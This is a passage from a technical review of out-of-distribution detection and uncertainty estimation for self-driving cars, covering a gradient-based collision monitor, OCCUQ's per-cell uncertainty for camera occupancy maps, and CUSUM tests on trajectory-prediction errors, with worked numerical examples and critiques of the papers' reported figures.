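AUROC hides this problem because it involves no threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise OOD research for paying little attention to the choice of threshold. Mittag and colleagues report the results at a threshold separately from the AUROC. Even with the right direction, a threshold can produce more false alarms than planned. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that a detector calibrated on its training data had 1.94 times the intended false positive rate because the later ID data had drifted.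 At that ratio, a threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar scenes would flag nearly 10%.

### Warnings one second before a collision

The third test uses Highway, a simple traffic simulator, and is more directly related to safety than a test on a change of city. De Vita and colleagues trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning for each of three tasks and recorded 10,000 collision-free episodes. They trained a separate monitor on these episodes to forecast the last five time steps, or one second, of a track. They tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact.

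| Task | Autoencoder | Masked autoencoder | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Intersection | 64.3% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Roundabout | 85.1% | 85.8% | 91.1% | 95.8% |

Merging was easy for every method, so the intersection is the informative case, and there the gradient score is 28 points ahead of the next best. Unlike the monitor on *Shifts*, this detector has its own encoder and needs nothing from inside the policy. However, it can only detect whether the motion is unusual compared with the recorded episodes, not whether the policy has learned to handle it.

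Half of the test episodes ended in collisions, which would be much rarer on a road. If the scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 95.8% would allow a threshold that detects 90% of collisions and flags 12% of safe episodes. In this test, that threshold would produce 900 correct alarms and about 120 false ones. If only one episode in a thousand ended in a collision, about one alarm in 140 would be correct. At five scores a second, a false alarm rate of 1% per score would average one false alarm every 20 seconds.

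One second is also too short a warning for a remote operator to use, though an automatic brake could. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in that time, and it needs about 12 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once. In De Vita and colleagues' roundabout example, the score peaks four steps, or 0.8 seconds, before the collision.

### Running time and the missing error estimate

In the simulator, the policy takes about 1 ms per step, and the monitor takes about 3 ms with a small decoder or 4 ms with a transformer decoder. De Vita and colleagues note that their code is not optimised and that 4 ms is a small part of a 100 ms cycle. They assign the remaining 96 ms to perception and localisation, but the policy and any other modules must also run in that time.

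The extra forward pass probably takes most of the monitor's time, since Huang and colleagues describe the computation needed for a gradient of the last layer alone as negligible. The two modules of Wiederer and colleagues need no extra pass and add only 0.14 ms. The hardware and networks differ, so the ratio between these times is only a rough guide. The better detection on *Shifts* clearly takes more time, but both checks are still fast enough for a car.

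The gradient score can replace only the OOD part of the joint framework, since it does not estimate the forecast's error in familiar scenes. For example, a car waiting at a T-junction without indicating stands still in both halves of its observed track. The decoder can forecast the second half almost perfectly, but nobody knows which way the car will turn. A planner would still need something like the error network to estimate the forecast's error in such scenes.

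## Single-pass uncertainty for camera-based 3D occupancy maps

The gradient score can only monitor road users that the perception module has already found and tracked, so it may miss a crate lying in the road. A 3D occupancy map can avoid this problem because it divides the space around the car into small cells and labels every cell. An object can then show up as occupied space even if the network has no category for it. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns et al., 2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to each cell of a map built from camera images, and needs only one forward pass to compute it.

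### From six cameras to 640,000 cells

The map has 200 × 200 × 16 cells, each half a metre across, so it covers 100 by 100 metres to a height of 8 metres. For each cell the network outputs a probability for each of 17 classes, one of which is empty space.

Heidrich and colleagues started from a network called SurroundOcc. It extracts features from six camera images, locates each point of a 3D grid in those images, and gathers the features found there. Later layers let neighbouring cells influence one another and refine the grid from coarse to fine. A final prediction head turns each cell's features into class probabilities. Lidar provides the training labels, but the trained network uses only cameras.

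The maps are still inaccurate. On nuScenes, SurroundOcc reaches a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 20.8%. The IoU for a class is the number of cells that both the map and the labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over all classes.

### Two uncertainties from one pass

OCCUQ adapts a method for image classifiers, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). It uses the entropy of a cell's class probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty and estimates epistemic uncertainty from the density of the cell's features. A Gaussian mixture could provide both estimates, since it can also classify, but its aleatoric estimate is worse. In one network that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* tested, the mixture's confidence was off by 4.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the usual output layer.

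Heidrich and colleagues replaced SurroundOcc's head with a five-layer one and trained the network. They then ran the training scenes through the network once, took 32 features per cell from the head's second-to-last layer, and fitted one normal distribution per class to up to 200 million cells. A cell's epistemic uncertainty is the negative log-likelihood of its features under the mixture of these distributions, the same density score that Wiederer and colleagues use for whole road users.

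OCCUQ averages over all cells to get the uncertainty of the scene. Fitting the mixture requires no OOD examples and adds only 17,952 parameters to a network of 180 million. However, OCCUQ is only partly post-hoc because it requires training the new head first.

The new head is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one. The density would then be high for both. Distances between features should therefore reflect distances between inputs:

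$$c_1\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\;c_2\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower limit stops different inputs from merging, and the upper limit restricts how much trivial differences can grow. Each block in the head adds a correction g(x) to its input x, which is called a residual connection. If g scales distances by a factor of at most 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart come out between 5 and 15 apart. Spectral normalisation controls this factor by rescaling each layer's weights according to the most they can lengthen any vector.

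Heidrich and colleagues normalise only the head and assume that the much larger network before it also maps different inputs to different features. If that network gives a crate and a patch of road the same features, the head cannot distinguish them.

### Adjusting the confidence of one cell

Temperature scaling is a standard correction for overconfident networks. It divides the network's raw class scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 evens out the probabilities without changing which class is most likely. Engineers normally fit one T on familiar data and use it everywhere, so it cannot adjust when the data shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out that researchers long tested such corrections mostly on familiar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on satellite images under heavy cloud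 and found that the correction left one network's calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after.

OCCUQ instead raises T when a scene is more uncertain than the training average. The paper prints the rule as T multiplied by λ(ū − ū_train), where ū is the uncertainty of the current scene and λ sets the sensitivity. Taken literally, this gives an average scene a temperature of zero and a more familiar one a negative temperature. The intended rule is presumably closer to

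$$T_{\text{new}}=T_{\text{train}}\left[1+\lambda\left(\bar{u}-\bar{u}_{\text{train}}\right)\right]$$

Suppose a cell 20 metres ahead belongs to a car. For simplicity, this example uses one feature instead of 32 and only two classes. Empty cells make up 90% of the training data and have a mean feature value of 0, while car cells make up 10% and have a mean of 6. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1. On a clear day the cell's feature is 6 and its uncertainty is 3.2. In fog the feature rises to 9 and the uncertainty to 7.7.

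The raw scores may be the same with and without the fog. If they are 4 for "car" and 1 for "empty" in both cases, the network is 95% confident each time. Suppose the fog raises the scene's average uncertainty by 2, with λ = 0.5 and a training temperature of 1. The new temperature is 2, and the confidence falls to 82%.

The paper's notation suggests that T depends on the scene's average rather than on the individual cell. If so, confidence drops in all cells together, including those that an undamaged camera sees clearly.

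### Detecting damaged images

Heidrich and colleagues compared clean nuScenes images with artificially damaged copies from the MultiCorrupt dataset. They used five kinds of damage, including fog, snow and missing cameras, at three strengths each. In a second test, they damaged only the front camera's image.

| Method | AUROC, whole scene | AUROC, front camera only | Time per frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
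| Entropy of one model | 54.1% | 50.0% | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Dropout, 5 passes | 63.0% | 51.2% | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Ensemble, 3 models | 68.5% | 54.3% | 1.26 s | 21.3 GB |
| Ensemble, 5 models | 69.6% | 55.3% | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
| OCCUQ | 80.2% | 57.8% | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

OCCUQ detected damaged scenes best and added only about 0.03 seconds, or 7%, to the running time. Computing the map itself takes most of that time. Each frame takes 0.45 seconds, more than twice the 200 ms between updates in Yandex's perception system, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 6 metres in that time.

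The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensembles because Heidrich and colleagues scored them by the entropy of their averaged probabilities, which mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement among an ensemble's models might have worked better, as it did in the weather forecasting part of *Shifts*.

OCCUQ also had an advantage because its number of layers was chosen using results on these same corruptions. This probably did not decide the comparison, since a simpler head with three layers and no residual connections still reached 77.0%, well ahead of the five-model ensemble.

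Even with its 80.2%, OCCUQ raises many false alarms. Its false positive rate was 56% at a 95% true positive rate. If damaged scenes count as positives, OCCUQ flags more than half of the clean scenes when it is set to catch 95% of the damaged ones.

The new module did not make the maps more accurate on damaged images. SurroundOcc's mIoU was 14.1% with or without it, while an ensemble of five models raised it to 14.8%. Ensembles are easier to combine here than in object detection, because every model labels the same cells and there are no boxes to match. OCCUQ's robustness gain therefore consists of better detection and the better calibration described below. Heidrich and colleagues did not connect the map to a planner, so they have no evidence about safer driving.

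### A fault in one camera

OCCUQ's AUROC fell from 80.2% to 57.8% when only the front camera was faulty, and its false positive rate at 95% true positives rose to 94%, about what random scores would give. OCCUQ could therefore easily fail to detect mud on a car's front camera, leaving the car without a warning.

Averaging may be the main cause, although the paper does not specify which cells enter the score in this test. One of six cameras affects very roughly a sixth of the cells, so the average over the whole grid shifts a sixth as far as it would if every cell were affected. With normally distributed scores, if the full shift gives an AUROC of 80.2%, a sixth of that shift would give about 56%, close to the measured result. If so, the uncertainty of the affected cells might be clearly raised, and a separate average for each camera's field of view would show the increase.

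If Heidrich and colleagues averaged only the cells in front of the car, the result is more worrying, because it would mean the cell scores hardly change with the fault. Either way, a good score for whole scenes is weak evidence that the map can locate a problem, and a planner needs the location to decide whether to slow down or just avoid changing lanes.

### Calibration on damaged images

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. Evaluators sort the predictions into bins b by confidence and compute

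$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin. If 600 cells have a confidence of 90% and 80% of them are right, and another 400 have a confidence of 60% and 55% are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8%.

| Method | Fixed T, clean | Fixed T, damaged | Adjusted T, clean | Adjusted T, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
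| One model | 2.80% | 3.50% | 2.71% | 3.43% |
| Ensemble, 5 models | 1.65% | 1.93% | 1.54% | 1.73% |
| OCCUQ | 2.84% | 3.52% | 1.99% | 1.71% |

The adjustment halved OCCUQ's error on damaged images, although Heidrich and colleagues had tuned λ only on clean ones. The same rule barely helped the ordinary model, so the density evidently supplies information that the ordinary model's output probabilities lack. The ensemble was almost as well calibrated as OCCUQ on damaged images and better calibrated on clean ones, but OCCUQ needed only about a fifth of the time and memory.

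All these calibration errors are suspiciously small for maps this inaccurate. Without temperature scaling, damage raised the single model's ECE only from 5.8% to 6.5%, while its mIoU fell by a third. Empty cells, which make up most of the grid and are easy to label, probably dominate the average. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ProOOD*, measured calibration separately for geometry and class labels in another occupancy network, using scenes with unfamiliar objects. The ECE was 4.9% for geometry but 51.1% for class labels and 57.5% for rare classes. An overall ECE of 1.7% therefore doesn't show that the labels on occupied cells can be trusted.

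### The 2021 objection to single-pass methods

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2021) tested several methods that, like OCCUQ, derive uncertainty from a network's features without repeated passes. These methods detected OOD data well but were poorly calibrated under realistic distribution shifts.

Their main evidence comes from the CARLA simulator. They trained networks to label every pixel of midday street images, then lowered the sun in small steps until it was below the horizon. They ranked the images by uncertainty and scored how closely accuracy fell in the same order, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 a perfect one. Monte Carlo dropout scored 91.2. A single-pass method that fits Gaussian mixtures, as OCCUQ does, scored 72.5, and another that uses a Gaussian process scored 66.7. An ordinary network's entropy scored 25.9.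 Dropout also scored highest when the weather changed.

OCCUQ's temperature adjustment does not fully answer this objection, because the two papers mean different things by calibration. Postels and colleagues call an uncertainty calibrated if it is higher where the network is less accurate. OCCUQ uses ECE, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the network is right. If the uncertainty score only detected damaged scenes, and confidence was lowered by the same amount in all of them, ECE could improve a good deal even though the score would not show which scenes had the worst maps. Answering the objection would require ranking damaged scenes by uncertainty and comparing the ranking with map accuracy, a test that Heidrich and colleagues do not report.

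The kind of shift also matters. When Postels and colleagues rotated small images or added noise to them, several single-pass methods performed about as well as dropout. A clear gap appeared only when the lighting changed in street scenes. MultiCorrupt's fog and snow are closer to driving conditions than noise on small images, but they are still effects added to images from ordinary drives.

The objection does not clearly apply to OCCUQ either. OCCUQ adapts a method that Postels and colleagues tested only on image classification, where it did worse than dropout at both tasks. For example, with a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the original method's AUROC for detecting house numbers was 69.0%, against 85.2% for dropout. OCCUQ beat dropout by 17 points, so the adaptation to occupancy maps worked better than the 2021 results suggested it would.

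It is unclear how much of this success comes from the spectral normalisation. Postels and colleagues found no link between the strength of such constraints and OOD detection performance. Heidrich and colleagues varied the residual connections instead. Adding them raised the AUROC from 67.4% to 80.2% in a five-layer head but lowered it from 77.0% to 75.8% in a three-layer head.

### New cities and unfamiliar objects

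Evidence from a real change of place arrived in 2026, for object detection. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, trained and calibrated a camera-based 3D detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Each detected object gets its own temperature:

$$T(z)=T\left[1+\gamma\tanh\big(s\,d(z)\big)\right]$$

Here d(z) is how far the log-density of the object's features lies above or below the average, s is a learned sensitivity, and γ limits how much an extreme density can change the temperature. An object with average density keeps the ordinary T. This fixes the problem in OCCUQ's printed formula and avoids lowering the confidence of a whole scene at once.

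In Singapore, adding the density signal cut the calibration error of temperature scaling from 8.5% to 8.0%. It cut the error of isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that maps confidence to observed accuracy with a step function that never decreases, from 5.1% to 3.6%. The best version with the density signal had an error of 7.2% under ten kinds of artificial damage, slightly below the 7.4% without the signal but well above the 3.0% on clean data.

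Most of these results use a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a more flexible density than a Gaussian mixture. The mixture is faster, taking 0.58 ms compared with 8.99 ms for the flow, but it added practically nothing for class confidence, at least in the camera detector. When Beemelmanns and colleagues used the mixture on the damaged data, that detector's classification error was 7.43%, compared with 7.45% for the best correction that ignores density.

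Another approach gives each cell a set of possible labels, such as "car or truck", instead of one label with a confidence score. *Α-OCC* (Su et al.) chooses these sets so that they contain the true label at a specified rate, and reports sets up to 90% smaller than those of earlier methods. Such guarantees normally require new data to resemble the calibration data, so they can fail under distribution shift.

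Heidrich and colleagues give individual examples of how OCCUQ responds to unfamiliar objects, such as a construction site where its uncertainty is high around traffic cones and rare signs. They do not measure how often it flags such objects. *ProOOD* describes OCCUQ as mainly a method for sensor failures, and its tests support that description.

Detecting unusual objects is a different problem from detecting fog, because an object such as a crate changes only a few cells, while fog changes nearly all of them. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, used an image generator to insert 26 kinds of unusual objects into street images, and also tested on lidar recordings that contained real ones. Their detector, which scores individual cells, had an AUROC of 65.5% and 47.9% on the two artificial datasets and 65.4% on the real one.

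These figures depend heavily on how evaluators treat empty cells. When cells the network considered empty kept their own scores, the AUROC rose to 76.6% on the first dataset and fell to 36.7% on the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer a measure based on precision, the share of flagged cells that lie on or near an unusual object. Precision on the real objects, averaged over all detection rates with a tolerance of 1.2 metres, was 11.4%. The group's 2026 method raised it to 24.2%, with a slightly lower AUROC.

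In one of their street recordings, the occupancy network labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle, but the OOD score flagged it as unusual, running at nine frames per second on an RTX 3090. Such a detector is useful because a planner relying on the label might predict that the box would move. Neither of the two papers tested OCCUQ on its objects, so it is unknown whether a density fitted to 17 familiar classes would also have flagged the box.

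## Watching only the prediction errors: the cumulative sum test

OCCUQ, the gradient score and the two modules of Wiederer and colleagues all need features from inside a network. A carmaker that buys a closed predictor has only its forecasts and, a few seconds later, the paths that road users took. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) presents a test that needs only these data. It computes the errors of past forecasts and raises an alarm when they no longer look like the errors in familiar traffic.

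The paper focuses mainly on "deceptive" shifts, which a human observer would hardly notice. In its example, a vehicle steers slightly around debris on the road. The predictor mistakes this for a lane change, the automated car brakes hard, and the car behind may hit it.

### A change in the stream of errors

At each time step t, the monitor receives one error e, such as the ADE of an earlier forecast for one chosen vehicle. The errors follow a probability density f in familiar traffic, then switch to another density, g, at some unknown step. Quickest change detection means looking for that step while the data are still coming in. Guo and colleagues use a method first developed for quality control in factories.

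Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the shift and the alarm. Guo and colleagues average it over many runs and take the worst case across possible shift start times and preceding errors. Mean time to false alarm is the average number of steps until an alarm when no shift ever happens. A lower alarm threshold shortens both, so a delay is hard to interpret without the corresponding mean time to false alarm.

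The cumulative sum test also changes what counts as OOD. In *Shifts*, a dry, straight street in Ann Arbor is OOD because of its location. The test raises no alarm there as long as the forecasts are as good as in Moscow, which avoids needless caution.

### The rule, with eight errors

The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) adds up evidence for the shift:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0$$

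The logarithm is positive if the new error is more likely under g than under f, and negative if it is less likely. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a mean that rises from 2 metres in familiar traffic to 4 metres after the shift. The logarithm then simplifies to 2(e − 3), so errors above 3 metres raise S and smaller ones lower it. In this invented example, the shift begins at step 5 and the threshold is 7.

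| Step | Error (m) | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.7 | +3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | +2.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.2 | +0.4 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 4.6 | +3.2 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 4.3 | +2.6 | 9.2 |

The alarm comes at step 8, on the fourth error after the shift began. The largest error is at step 3, when traffic was still normal, perhaps because a driver braked suddenly. A threshold on single errors set high enough to avoid an alarm at step 3 would also have missed every error after the shift. CUSUM can distinguish the two situations because the errors after the shift stay high.

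The zero in the formula stops S from becoming negative. In this example, each error in familiar traffic lowers the sum by 2 on average. Without the zero, the sum would be near −1,000 after 500 ordinary steps, and it would take about 500 shifted errors to bring it back to zero.

### The guarantee

Guo and colleagues rely on a known theorem about CUSUM. Engineers choose the highest false-alarm rate α they will accept per step and set the threshold to |ln α|. The actual rate then stays at or below α, and the delay is roughly

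$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{|\ln\alpha|}{D},\qquad D=\int g(e)\,\ln\frac{g(e)}{f(e)}\,de$$

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities, is the average amount S rises per step after the shift, ignoring the limit that keeps S from falling below zero. In the example D is 2, so a threshold of 7 gives a delay of about 3.5 steps. No other test has a shorter worst-case delay at the same false-alarm rate.

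Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the average time between them. If the steps are half a second apart, a threshold of 6.9 gives one false alarm per 1,000 steps, or one every eight minutes. Raising the threshold to 11.2 reduces this to one every ten hours and adds only about two steps, or one second, to the delay.

The formula for the delay becomes exact only as α approaches zero, and the theorem assumes that engineers know both densities. The theorem's standard form also assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not on the road. On the ApolloScape dataset, each forecast covers six time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share five of their six target positions. Sudden braking will therefore raise several errors in a row. If the 4.7-metre error in the example had occurred three times in succession, S would have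 reached 10.2 and caused a false alarm.

The streams in the experiments may have hidden this problem. In one illustration on ApolloScape the shift starts at step 490. At two steps per second that is four minutes into the stream, but ApolloScape's recordings last about one minute each. The stream presumably joins several recordings, and errors from separate recordings are less alike than consecutive errors from one drive. (Ordinary traffic also alternates between easy and hard stretches, and two of the researchers later adapted the test to this.)

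### Full, partial and no knowledge of the shifted errors

Engineers can estimate f from the errors on familiar data. Estimating g is much harder, because they would need to know how wrong the predictor will be in scenes they have not anticipated. Guo and colleagues therefore tested several versions.

With full knowledge, f and g are two-component Gaussian mixtures, which fitted the errors well both before and after the shift. With partial knowledge, engineers know only the mean and variance of the shifted errors, so they replace g with a single normal distribution ĝ. Another partial-knowledge version also replaces f with a single normal distribution.

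An approximation works only if S tends to fall before the shift and rise after it. When ĝ replaces g, the average change per step after the shift is

$$D(g\,\|\,f)-D(g\,\|\,\hat g)$$

so the approximation has to be closer to the truth than the familiar errors are. For one predictor on ApolloScape the paper gives 0.203 − 0.041, which is positive. With both densities replaced, the average change before the shift is only −0.046 in the same example. S would then tend to fall very slowly, and ordinary fluctuations could easily push it up to the threshold.

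A separate table of average changes conflicts with these figures, listing D(g‖f) as 1.01 instead of 0.203 for the same predictor, dataset and error measure. At a threshold of 7, the theoretical delay is 7 steps if the value is 1.01 and 35 steps if it is 0.203.

If nothing is known about the shifted errors, Guo and colleagues use f itself, moved up by an assumed amount κ:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f(e_t-\kappa)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

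They prove that, as false alarms become rarer, this version's longest delay across all true shifts of at least κ approaches the shortest that any test could guarantee for those shifts. The proof assumes that the shift either moves the whole distribution of errors upwards without otherwise changing it, or produces a blend of several such moves.

If κ is too large, the test can miss a real shift. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a true shift of η changes S by κ(η − κ/2) per step on average. With a true shift of 2.5 metres, this is 2.0 for κ = 1, zero for κ = 5 and −25 for κ = 10. Guo and colleagues tested the same three values and found that only κ = 1 detected the shift. A small κ is therefore safer, but it takes longer to detect a large shift. Guo and Su (2025) give the same advice in *Dynamic Aware*.

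### Delays on ApolloScape

Guo and colleagues randomly selected 2,500 scenes from each of three datasets of recorded traffic: ApolloScape from Beijing, NGSIM from two American highways, and nuScenes. They tested two predictors that each output a single path per vehicle. GRIP++ represents the traffic as a graph and won a 2019 ApolloScape competition. FQA uses attention to model how road users influence one another.

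Two standard statistical tests serve as comparisons. The Z-score measures how many standard deviations the newest error lies from the average of a recent window. The chi-square test compares how often errors of each size occur in a window with how often they normally occur. The table gives average delays for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, with ADE as the error and all thresholds set to give the same mean time to false alarm.

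| Test | Information used | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, two mixtures | Full distribution before and after the shift | 3 |
| CUSUM, mixture and single normal | Full distribution before, mean and variance after | 5 |
| CUSUM, two single normals | Mean and variance before and after | 8 |
| Z-score | Recent errors | 15 |
| Chi-square | Frequencies in a recent window | 50 |

Guo and colleagues claim that CUSUM detects shifts 95% faster than classical methods. This matches the comparison with the slowest test, which took 50 steps while CUSUM took 3, a 94% reduction. Compared with the Z-score, the reduction is 80% for the best version of CUSUM and 47% for the version with two single normal distributions.

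Even that comparison gives CUSUM an advantage, because all three versions in the table use information about the shift they are supposed to detect, while the Z-score uses none. The Z-score is also poorly suited to a lasting shift, because the larger errors soon enter its window and raise the average that it compares new errors with.

In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Guo, Banerjee and Su list the test with two single normals under "unknown knowledge", although it still needs the mean and variance of the shifted errors. Their comparison omits the version that assumes a shift κ and needs no such information. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) later reported a detection delay of 16.4 steps for that version with κ = 2, compared with 25.8 for a CUSUM test that assumed the wrong normal distribution. In another experiment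 in that paper, the test with two mixtures took about 36 steps instead of 3. The data and thresholds differ, but a delay of 3 steps is not typical of the method.

The delays of 3, 5 and 8 steps share a mean time to false alarm, but its value is also unclear. The workshop version plots delay against the logarithm of this time. At a logarithm of 3, the test with a mixture and a single normal takes 25 steps, and the one with two single normals takes 30. Cutting these delays to 5 and 8 steps would require lower thresholds, which would cause more frequent false alarms. If the logarithm is to base ten, a value of 3 means 1,000 steps, or about eight minutes at two steps per second. False alarms at the reported delays would then come more often than every eight minutes, too often for a system meant to hand control back to a human driver.

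A single run that Guo and colleagues illustrate is also slower than the averages. In this run, which uses GRIP++ on ApolloScape with a threshold of 7, the alarm comes 14 steps after the shift, or 17 in the workshop version of the paper. Theory predicts 3.5 steps with the D of 1.98 they report for two mixtures, and 13 steps with the average change of 0.54 they report for two single normals, so the illustrated run may use single normals.

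### Error increases that do not match the table

Guo and colleagues report how much the shift increased forecast errors on average. Not all of these averages follow from their table, which lists errors before and after the shift for each of the six combinations of predictor and dataset.

| Error measure | Stated average increase | Average of the six increases in the table |
|---|---|---|
| ADE | 148.8% | 93% |
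| Error at the final position | 176.2% | 146% |
| Root mean squared error | 50.1% | 52% |

The 2026 workshop version repeats both the table and the stated averages. Averaging the errors before computing the increase does not reproduce the stated averages, as it gives only 71% for ADE. The root mean squared error falls slightly after the shift in three of the six combinations, although the paper describes the errors as consistently worse.

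Some of the table's entries cannot be right as they stand. The root mean squared error of a set of distances is never smaller than their average, yet for GRIP++ on NGSIM the table lists a root mean squared error of 1.23 metres and an average of 4.35 metres. Different units in different columns might explain this.

A larger change in the errors is easier to detect, so the delays depend partly on how much the shift raised ADE. ADE rose by 147% for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, from 1.68 to 4.15 metres, but by only 40% on nuScenes. The advertised delays come from ApolloScape, where the shift raised ADE most. Detection should take longer when a car meets a milder shift.

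### Waiting for the true path

The delays in the table start when the first errors from the shifted scenes arrive. On the road, those errors arrive late because the car has to see where a vehicle went before it can work out how wrong the forecast was.

A forecast on ApolloScape covers six steps. If the steps are half a second apart, the car must wait three seconds for the complete error of its first forecast in the new scene. Adding the detection delay of three steps brings the total to nine steps, or 4.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 63 metres. With the test that uses two single normals, the total is 7 seconds and 97 metres. Both CUSUM and the Z-score need the same three-second wait, so including it makes CUSUM's delay 57% shorter than the Z-score's, instead of 80% shorter. On nuScenes, forecasts cover 12 steps, so at the same step interval and speed the first complete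 error would arrive after six seconds and 83 metres.

The first signs can come somewhat earlier if the shift is in how vehicles move, because forecasts made just before the shift extend past its start. Scoring only the first second of each forecast would also shorten the delay by two seconds on ApolloScape, but the early part of a forecast probably provides less evidence of a shift. For GRIP++ on that dataset, the shift multiplied the error at the final position by about four and ADE by only about 2.5.

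Forecasting motion that has already happened, as De Vita and colleagues do, would remove the wait, but it requires access to the encoder. On *Shifts*, the error of such a forecast was also nearly useless by itself.

In the experiments, the true path comes from a dataset, but a car has only the output of its own tracker. The error it measures therefore includes the tracker's mistakes, and engineers should fit f to errors measured the same way. If a vehicle turns off or disappears behind a bus before the three seconds are over, the car never gets the complete error for that forecast.

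A warning that arrives after 63 metres is too late when another vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead. It is more useful when a problem persists. For example, an error monitor in the first Waymo car to hit the towed pickup might have raised an alarm soon enough to warn the second, if the cars shared alarms.

### Shifts made by small perturbations

Guo and colleagues created the shifts in these experiments by altering one position in the target vehicle's observed track in recorded scenes, not by testing in a new city or different weather. Their method, which comes from research on adversarial attacks, searches for small changes that make the forecast much worse while the motion stays physically plausible. In their 2026 paper, Guo and Su use a similar method, limit the change to 1 metre at any point, and find that changes averaging half a metre raise ADE by 148%.

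Building a test this way makes sense because measuring a delay requires knowing exactly when the shift began, and Guo and Su point out that natural changes in traffic have no clear starting point. For example, a car that drives from dry streets into snow passes through slush first.

The drawback is that the method selects changes because they increase the forecast error, which is also what the monitor measures. The experiments therefore show how fast CUSUM reacts once errors have risen sharply, but not whether snow, a new city or an unusual vehicle would raise the errors enough to cause an alarm.

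The *Shifts* results suggest that CUSUM would often fail to detect a change of city, or at least fail to detect it soon. The single behavioural-cloning model's weighted ADE was only about 0.3 metres higher on OOD scenes than on ID scenes. If, for illustration, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, D is about 0.045. At one false alarm per 1,000 steps, CUSUM would then need about 150 steps even if the distribution of the shifted errors were known exactly. That is 30 seconds at Yandex's five updates a second, or more than 400 metres of driving at 50 km/h. The version with κ = 1 would be no use, because S would fall by 0.2 per step on average even after the shift.

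If forecasts in a new city are only 0.3 metres worse on average, the car may not need an alarm. But a small average increase can include a few very bad forecasts, and a test that responds only to a run of large errors may miss a single bad one.

### No estimate for the current forecast

CUSUM cannot replace the uncertainty module of Wiederer and colleagues because it uses only the errors of earlier forecasts. When a car waits at a T-junction without indicating, their error network can predict a large error before the car moves. The earlier errors were probably small while the car stood still, so S is close to zero, although the current forecast may be wrong by the width of the junction. The planner therefore cannot use S to leave more room for this car than for others.

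Guo and Su (2026) accept this division of labour. They leave error estimates in familiar traffic to the predictor's own uncertainty quantification and describe their monitor as a complement that triggers a fallback when conditions become OOD.

The experiments also follow only one vehicle per scene. A car in city traffic may have 20 road users around it, and a separate monitor for each would multiply the false alarms. If each monitor independently produces one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the car gets one every 50 steps, or every 25 seconds at two steps per second. Raising every threshold by ln 20, which is about 3, restores the original rate. In the example with D = 2, this adds 1.5 steps to the delay.

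Guo, Banerjee and Su justify their approach partly by saying that frameworks combining uncertainty quantification with OOD detection require a lot of computation, citing Wiederer and colleagues as an example. Ensembles of large networks do, but Wiederer and colleagues' two modules add only 0.14 ms. CUSUM also requires little computation, since it needs no extra forward pass and each step takes little more than evaluating two densities and storing the last few forecasts until their outcomes arrive.

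Both checks take little computation, so the better argument for CUSUM is that it needs no access to the predictor's internals. It is more model-agnostic than the modules because it works with any predictor whose forecasts engineers can record and compare with what happened. After an update to the predictor, they only have to collect new errors and refit f, even if the supplier doesn't reveal what changed.

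## Error monitors that allow for easy and hard traffic

Plain CUSUM uses a single distribution for all errors in familiar traffic. Guo and Su found that these errors form two clusters, one low and one high, and that a car's errors can stay in one cluster for some time. Their Mode-Aware CUSUM keeps a separate sum for each cluster. Their later monitor compares whole blocks of errors with normal ones, so engineers don't need to know what shifted errors look like.

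### Low-error and high-error modes

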